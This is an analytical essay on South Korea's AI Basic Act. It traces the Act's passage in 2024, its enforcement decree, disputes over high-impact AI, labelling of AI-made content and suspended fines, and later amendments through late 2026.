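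Under the Act, government bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed for their effects on basic rights. This gives firms that sell to the state a small incentive to commission an assessment.

Members added a definition of affected persons, which none of the eleven earlier bills had clearly covered. Article 3 also sets out the principle that affected persons should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the reasons behind an AI system's result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. Chang and colleagues welcomed both changes but objected that the Act provided no remedies.

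If hiring software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant can report the operator to the ministry, which may investigate. If the operator has no plan for explaining the software's results, the ministry can order it to adopt one. But the Act gives the applicant no procedure for obtaining an explanation, a human review or compensation.

The Personal Information Protection Act fills part of the gap. Under Article 37-2, people can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or demand an explanation of it. But if a recruiter reviews the software's ranking before rejecting an applicant, the employer could argue that the decision was not fully automated.

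The ministry kept control of enforcement. Article 7 gave the National AI Committee a legal basis, with the president as chair and a majority of members from outside government, but the minister holds the fact-finding power. The groups had asked for military and intelligence AI to be on the high-risk list, but Article 4(2) excluded AI for defence or national security purposes, as defined by presidential decree, from the Act. The EU AI Act has a similar exclusion.

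Oh and Sangchul Park give different accounts of the groups' influence. Oh wrote that no lawmaker had fought to protect people's safety and rights. Park, who had advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the European approach, thinks the groups mattered a good deal. Park writes that ministry officials informally implied that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI, and included regulation because they needed support from civic groups and progressive members. The text fits Park's account of why the Act contains duties, but Oh is right that the parties conceded little on bans or remedies.

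### The last votes

The full committee approved the alternative unanimously on 26 November, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its details were not yet public that day. Choonsik Yoo (2024), in *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval*, expected the law to leave out high-performance models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. But Article 32 could cover them, depending on the threshold the government set.

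The civic groups had also drafted their own AI law, which Kim Nam-geun of the Democratic Party introduced as a legislative petition on 3 December. That night, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law, which the Assembly voted to end within hours. Members impeached Yoon on 14 December, but the AI bill continued through the Assembly because both parties presented it as a measure for people's livelihoods.

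On 17 December the bill reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks the wording of other committees' bills and whether they fit with existing law. The Asia Business Daily reported that members agreed the bill should pass promptly but raised several objections.

Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party objected to the defence exclusion, arguing that leaving its scope to a presidential decree meant excluding nearly everything. Kim asked whether the clause could protect acts like tracking lawmakers' locations during the recent "insurrection", and suggested treating defence AI as high-impact instead. Yoo Sang-im, the minister of science and ICT, answered that this was a basic law and that the Assembly could pass a separate one for defence if necessary. Kim's concern was hard to dismiss two weeks after martial law, because the executive would write the decree defining its own exemption.

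Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected that the fact-finding power in Article 40 had not been in the original bills. His complaint about procedure was fair, since witnesses at the public hearing had no chance to comment on the text. But without Article 40, the Act would have had no sanction behind its main duties on high-impact AI. The article was added hastily and worried companies, but it also met part of the civic groups' demand for enforcement.

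The culture ministry tried to reopen the question of training data. Jeong Hyang-mi, who headed its copyright bureau, asked unsuccessfully for a new paragraph in Article 31 requiring disclosure of a list of the data used to train generative AI. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party called this unacceptable and unnecessary, because the Act already deferred to special provisions in other laws. That deferral would help authors only if another law required the disclosure. The minister replied that Han Duck-soo, the prime minister and acting president, had settled the matter that morning, and suggested that Jeong had bypassed the hierarchy.

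The Assembly passed the Act on 26 December, and the minister promised to move quickly on its implementing rules and on support for industry. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 and then had a year to decide how large a model had to be for Article 32 to apply, which defence systems to exempt and what to add to the high-impact list.

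## The same disputes under the law, 2025 and 2026

Bae Kyung-hoon, who as head of LG AI Research had asked the committee in 2024 for minimal standards, later oversaw the enforcement decree that would fill in the Act's details. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025, after Yoon's removal from office, and appointed Bae minister of science and ICT. On 12 November, Bae's ministry published a draft decree for 40 days of comment. The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* quotes Bae as promising to reflect opinions from the field.

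Bae had until recently run a laboratory that the Act regulates, and the decree is close to what Bae had wanted as a witness. In September a ministry official promised "only the minimum necessary regulations", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. But Vice Minister Kang Do-hyun had described the law in much the same way a year before Bae became minister, so the ministry would probably have written a light decree under another minister too.

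### Which AI counts as high-impact

Industry began objecting within days of the vote. On 31 December 2024, the Korea Internet Corporations Association's research institute published a paper on the "paradox" of a law that is meant to promote industry but blocks it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. The association's chairman, Park Seong-ho, raised the complaint with the committee at another public hearing on 25 February 2025.

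Park told members that high-impact AI was hard to define, and that companies would struggle to respond quickly as the technology changed if they had to wait for subordinate rules and official interpretations. Choi Kyung-jin, a returning witness, blamed the uncertainty of terms like "high-impact" and "significant impact", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. A more detailed decree would have addressed Choi's concern, but detailed rules go out of date quickly, which was Park's worry.

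Under the draft decree, officials were to weigh the area in which a company uses the system, the severity of the risk, and the potential for infringing basic rights. Operators have to make this judgement themselves before they launch a product. If they are unsure, they can ask the ministry, which would answer within 30 days under the draft, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*.

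The draft also excused operators from duties they had already met under another law. A company that satisfied the Digital Medical Devices Act, for instance, would not have to prove the same things twice. This fits Choi's 2024 preference for sector rules and works well where those rules cover the same risk. In finance, however, the ministry pointed to the Electronic Financial Transactions Act, which mainly covers the security and reliability of electronic transactions. A bank could comply with it fully and still use a credit model that underrates some groups of applicants.

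The draft set the Article 32 threshold for very large systems at 10^26 computing operations used in training, ten times the EU's figure for its strictest category of general-purpose models. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* adds that a system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a significant risk to safety or basic rights. Officials can check a number more easily than they can judge risk, but a developer that trains efficiently can build a very capable model and stay below the threshold.

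Companies remained unsure about the Act after it and the decree took effect together. By September 2026, the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries about the Act, including 117 about whether a system was high-impact, according to The Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026) ("Gaps in interpretation throughout the AI Basic Act"). Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the newspaper that people could reasonably disagree about what a "significant impact" is. Seon wanted the test written into the Act or a binding decree so that companies could predict the result.

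The ministry chose to revise its guideline instead. It aimed to publish the revision in January 2027 and promised it by mid-2027 at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) ("High-impact AI criteria to be spelled out in the first half of next year"). A guideline is quicker to change than a decree, but it does not give companies the legal certainty that Seon had in mind.

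### A lender that builds its own AI

On 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar in Seoul that some companies could not tell whether the Act applied to them. Kang's main example was a lender that screens loans with AI it developed itself, as ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) ("How far does high-impact AI extend?") reported.

Suppose a bank writes a program to score loan applications, and an applicant with a low score is refused. Loan screening is on the Act's list, and losing a loan can affect someone's life considerably, so the program looks like high-impact AI. But the duties fall on AI business operators, and the Act recognises only two kinds:

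- a developer, which develops AI and provides it
- an AI-using business, which offers an AI product or service using AI that another operator has provided

The bank has developed AI, but it can argue that it is not a developer under the Act because it provides customers with loans and uses the AI only internally. It is not an AI-using business either, because nobody else supplied the AI. On this reading, the bank need not tell applicants about the program under Article 31(1), run a risk management plan or prepare explanations under Article 34(1), or try to assess the effects on basic rights under Article 35.

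If the bank had bought the same program from a software company, that company would be a developer and would have to manage the risks. The bank might still claim that it sells loans, not an AI service, but at least one operator would have duties. The narrow reading therefore gives banks a reason to build their own programs instead of buying them.

Kang said only that the wording left room to argue that in-house AI was exempt. There is a good case against that argument, because the Act names loan screening and hiring, and lenders and employers rarely give applicants their screening software. If keeping the software in-house were enough to escape the Act, this entry in the list would cover little more than software that companies buy from others. The ministry could reasonably treat a lending service that depends on AI as a way of providing AI.

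Even then, applicants might never hear about the program. The September 2025 outline of the decree waived the duty to notify users when an operator uses AI internally, and Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* ("Our company needs to draw an 'AI map'"), lists the same exception among the rules in force. Lee, a lawyer at Yoon & Yang, gives the example of employees summarising internal documents with generative AI, which does not by itself make their company an operator. An exception for them is sensible, but a credit score is also produced internally and mainly affects someone outside the company. Kang pointed out that applicants need to know about the AI before they can challenge a result or ask for redress.

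Kang was also unsure about insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring. Even if a person makes the final decision, someone would still have to work out how much the AI's score influenced that person. According to Kang, some companies were considering managing such services as a separate "medium-risk" group.

Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the same seminar that the Act dealt too little with compensation and with how developers and the companies running a system should share responsibility. Jeong wanted them to keep records that investigators could use to reconstruct an accident, which was similar to what the civic groups had asked for in 2024. But Jeong also wanted the government to assess the costs and benefits of new rules before the Assembly adopted them.

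### Labels on AI-made content

At the February 2025 hearing, Park complained that the Act left little room for exemptions from its labelling duties and asked the government to add some. The ministry did so in the decree, which exempts operators from giving notice when a service is for internal use or when it is already obvious that the service uses AI.

The ministry's guidelines, published the day the Act took effect, let operators label ordinary output with either a visible or audible mark or an invisible one, such as metadata that software can read. An operator that chooses an invisible mark must also tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Companies complained that this requirement made invisible marks practically useless to them. But the extra notice is a small burden, and without it most people looking at a picture would not know it carried a mark.

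According to Digital Today, deepfakes need a mark that people can perceive, and a video must show a logo throughout the part AI has altered. Under the draft decree, operators also had to consider users' age and physical condition. But the guidelines are not legally binding. Labelling was the most common subject of queries to the support desk, accounting for 212 of the 461.

The larger gap is that the Act does not punish people who remove the marks once content is circulating. Digital Today found instructions on social media and YouTube for doing this with tools built into Windows and Mac computers. Meanwhile, the police recorded 1,827 deepfake sex crimes between November 2024 and October 2025, about 50% more than in the previous twelve months.

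Two members proposed penalties in response. Kim Dae-sik of the People Power Party filed an amendment to the AI Basic Act that would require a code, text or symbol that users can clearly identify in the output itself. Anyone who damaged, forged or altered it could face a criminal fine of up to 20 million won. Cho In-chul, who had sponsored one of the 2024 AI bills, proposed changing the network law instead. Cho's bill would make large platforms support the marks and take technical measures against tampering, with administrative fines of up to 10 million won.

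Cho's approach is probably more useful against sexual deepfakes. People who make them are often committing a serious crime already, so a fine for removing a logo is unlikely to stop them. But a platform can preserve the machine-readable mark on an uploaded file and warn everyone who sees the file. Neither bill would do much about a foreign service that ignores Korean law.

Two bills from July 2026 would change the duty. One, from Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party, would exempt AI that only assists with simple editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background. The other, from Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party, would have developers add a machine-readable mark and service providers add one that people can recognise. Ahn's bill was still in committee in late September.

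A photo app might use another company's model to replace the background of a picture. At present the app's operator has to mark the result. Ahn's bill would have the model's developer embed an invisible mark, since the developer is technically better placed to do so, and have the app show a visible one. Kim's bill could exempt the picture from marking. That seems right for a product photo on a plain white background, but a generated background can also place a politician at a meeting that never happened. The exemption would therefore need to exclude changes that could mislead people.

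The stricter and looser bills are compatible, because Kim Dae-sik and Cho want to protect marks after operators add them, while Kim Woo-young wants operators to add fewer marks.

### Fines and their suspension

In February 2025, Park asked the committee to let the promotional parts of the Act take effect first and to phase in the regulation over a grace period of two to three years. Yoo Sang-im, the minister at the time, told the same meeting that Korean AI was more than a year behind the United States, which helps explain why companies thought regulation would be too great a distraction. Park also feared the ministry's fact-finding power under Article 40, saying that a competitor could trigger an inspection of a company by filing a false complaint.

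Although the Assembly did not postpone the duties, the ministry postponed the fines. In its September 2025 outline, the ministry promised a guidance period without stating the length, and in November it set a minimum of one year. Fines could therefore begin no earlier than 22 January 2027, two years after the government promulgated the Act. As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have announced an extension or sanctioned any operator.

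While fines are suspended, officials can still issue corrective orders, and they said they would rely on these and on advice. But an operator that ignored an order would not be fined. The suspension is easier to defend as a response to vague law than as help for a young industry, because it would be unfair to fine a lender that could not tell whether the law treated it as an operator. On that reasoning, the suspension may end too early, since the ministry could start imposing fines several months before it finishes the revised guideline on high-impact AI.

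Critics from opposite sides doubt that the duties make companies more accountable. In *통합적 접근의 명암* ("The light and shade of an integrated approach", 2025), Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, praise the Act's support for data, skills and industrial clusters as a possible model for other countries. But they think the Act over-regulates, and that its computing threshold, labels and high-impact category create paperwork without real responsibility. The civic groups objected that the Act protects people too little, because it bans nothing and gives those harmed by AI no remedy.

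Both criticisms apply to the bank, which could have a perfect risk management plan and still turn down a creditworthy applicant. ITIF wants the Assembly to restructure the law, while the groups want to keep the duties and add rights.

The Act's first year supports ITIF's complaint about uncertainty more than its broader claim of over-regulation. Companies have had to work out what the rules mean, but they have not yet been at risk of a fine. The groups' 2024 complaint about remedies still applies, and Jeong made much the same point two years later.

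### What became of Choi's three exceptions

Choi's data proposals have fared better than most of what the 2024 witnesses asked for, but the Assembly has taken them up mainly through other laws.

**Personal data.** On 20 August 2026, the Assembly passed an amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act that lets developers use lawfully collected personal data to develop AI, under some conditions. One condition concerns cases where pseudonymised or anonymous data would not be enough, according to Newspim's *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열렸다* (2026) ("The way opens to use personal data in AI development"). This is close to Choi's first exception, for original personal data.

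**Copyrighted works.** Choi's second exception, which would let developers train on works without consent and pay later, does not appear to have become law. DLA Piper notes that existing copyright rules continue to apply to AI. Lee Hoon-ki, the sponsor of another 2024 bill, filed an amendment on 26 June 2026 to state that developers may use training data that is not personal information. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act*, the aim is to clarify the legal basis for using such data. Most novels and songs are not personal information either, but it is unclear whether the amendment would affect authors' rights. It was presented as filling a gap left by the privacy law, and that purpose does not suggest a scheme for paying authors.

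**Public data.** In October 2026 the government completed amendments to the AI Basic Act and the Data Industry Act, both reported in Financial News' *AI기본법·데이터산업법 개정안 통과* (2026) ("Amendments to the AI Basic Act and Data Industry Act pass"). Newspim's *데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026) ("Linking and opening data becomes mandatory") reports that organisations that build training data in government-funded projects will have to supply it through AI Hub, a public data site, and that a single service will show where to find public and private data. The cabinet approved the changes on 13 October, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대* (2026) ("Wider access to AI data made in government projects").

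This helps developers, but it covers only data that the state has paid someone to prepare for training AI. Choi had wanted to license companies to use records that public bodies withhold. Opening only prepared data is safer for the people in those records, but it leaves most of them closed.

### Laws passed and bills proposed

The Assembly amended the AI Basic Act once before the Act took effect. On 30 December 2025, the Assembly merged nine bills into an amendment meant largely to give a legal basis to initiatives the government had announced since 2024, as MLex (2025) reported. Among other things, the amendment renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, defined training data and strengthened support for people who find AI hard to use.

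Some of these changes began on 21 July 2026. According to NewsTomato's *AI기본법 2막* (2026) ("The AI Basic Act, act two"), the ministry can now certify that a product uses AI, and from August certified products received advantages in public procurement, such as extra points in some bids. The original Act already favoured products assessed for their effects on basic rights. With the new certificate, suppliers gain an advantage simply for using AI, which is a weaker reason for a public body to prefer their products.

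Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) ("Half a year of the AI Basic Act"), a review published the same day, reported that the Assembly was still passing measures to support the industry while companies complained about the criteria for high-impact AI. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* ("From managing high-risk AI to relaxing labels"), Ahn Se-jun (2026) counted nine amendments filed by members between 22 June and 3 August. The table separates the main bills of 2026 from the laws that passed.

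| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First amendment of the AI Basic Act | December 2025 | Passed |
| Use of personal data to develop AI | August 2026 | Passed |
| Access to government-funded training data | October 2026 | Passed |
| Penalties for tampering with AI marks (Kim Dae-sik; Cho In-chul) | 2026 | Proposed |
| Limits set in advance on what AI agents may do (Kim Hyun) | June 2026 | Proposed |
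| Use of non-personal training data (Lee Hoon-ki) | June 2026 | Proposed |
| No labels for simple editing (Kim Woo-young) | July 2026 | Proposed |
| Security reviews before public bodies use AI (Chae Hyun-il) | July 2026 | Proposed |
| Labelling divided between developers and service providers (Ahn Cheol-soo) | July 2026 | Proposed |
| State control of models that threaten national security or public safety (Kim Seong-won) | August 2026 | Proposed |
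| AI that manages workers as high-impact AI (Jeon Jong-deok) | Summer 2026 | Proposed |

The laws that passed mostly promote the industry or open up data. Proposals to add, remove or divide operators' duties remained bills. The parties' positions were no more consistent than in 2024. Kim Seong-won, whose 2024 bill would have allowed new AI by default, now wanted the state to designate and manage dangerous models. Ahn wanted the Assembly to review the Act every year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party*.

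On 6 November 2026, to make AI lawmaking more orderly, the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. Assembly members had filed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* ("AI legislation to put amending existing laws first"). The committee also decided that the government should prefer clarifying existing standards for companies to adding duties, but should legislate quickly if misuse of AI began to threaten people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing law could not deal with it.

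These principles guide ministries but do not stop Assembly members from filing any bill they like. They also leave the bank's case open to dispute. Kang would say that calling an in-house lender an operator clarifies the law, while a bank that had considered itself exempt would see a new duty. Defence is the main exception to the rule against new laws. The strategy committee wants the government to consider a separate defence law, as Yoo Sang-im had suggested in December 2024.
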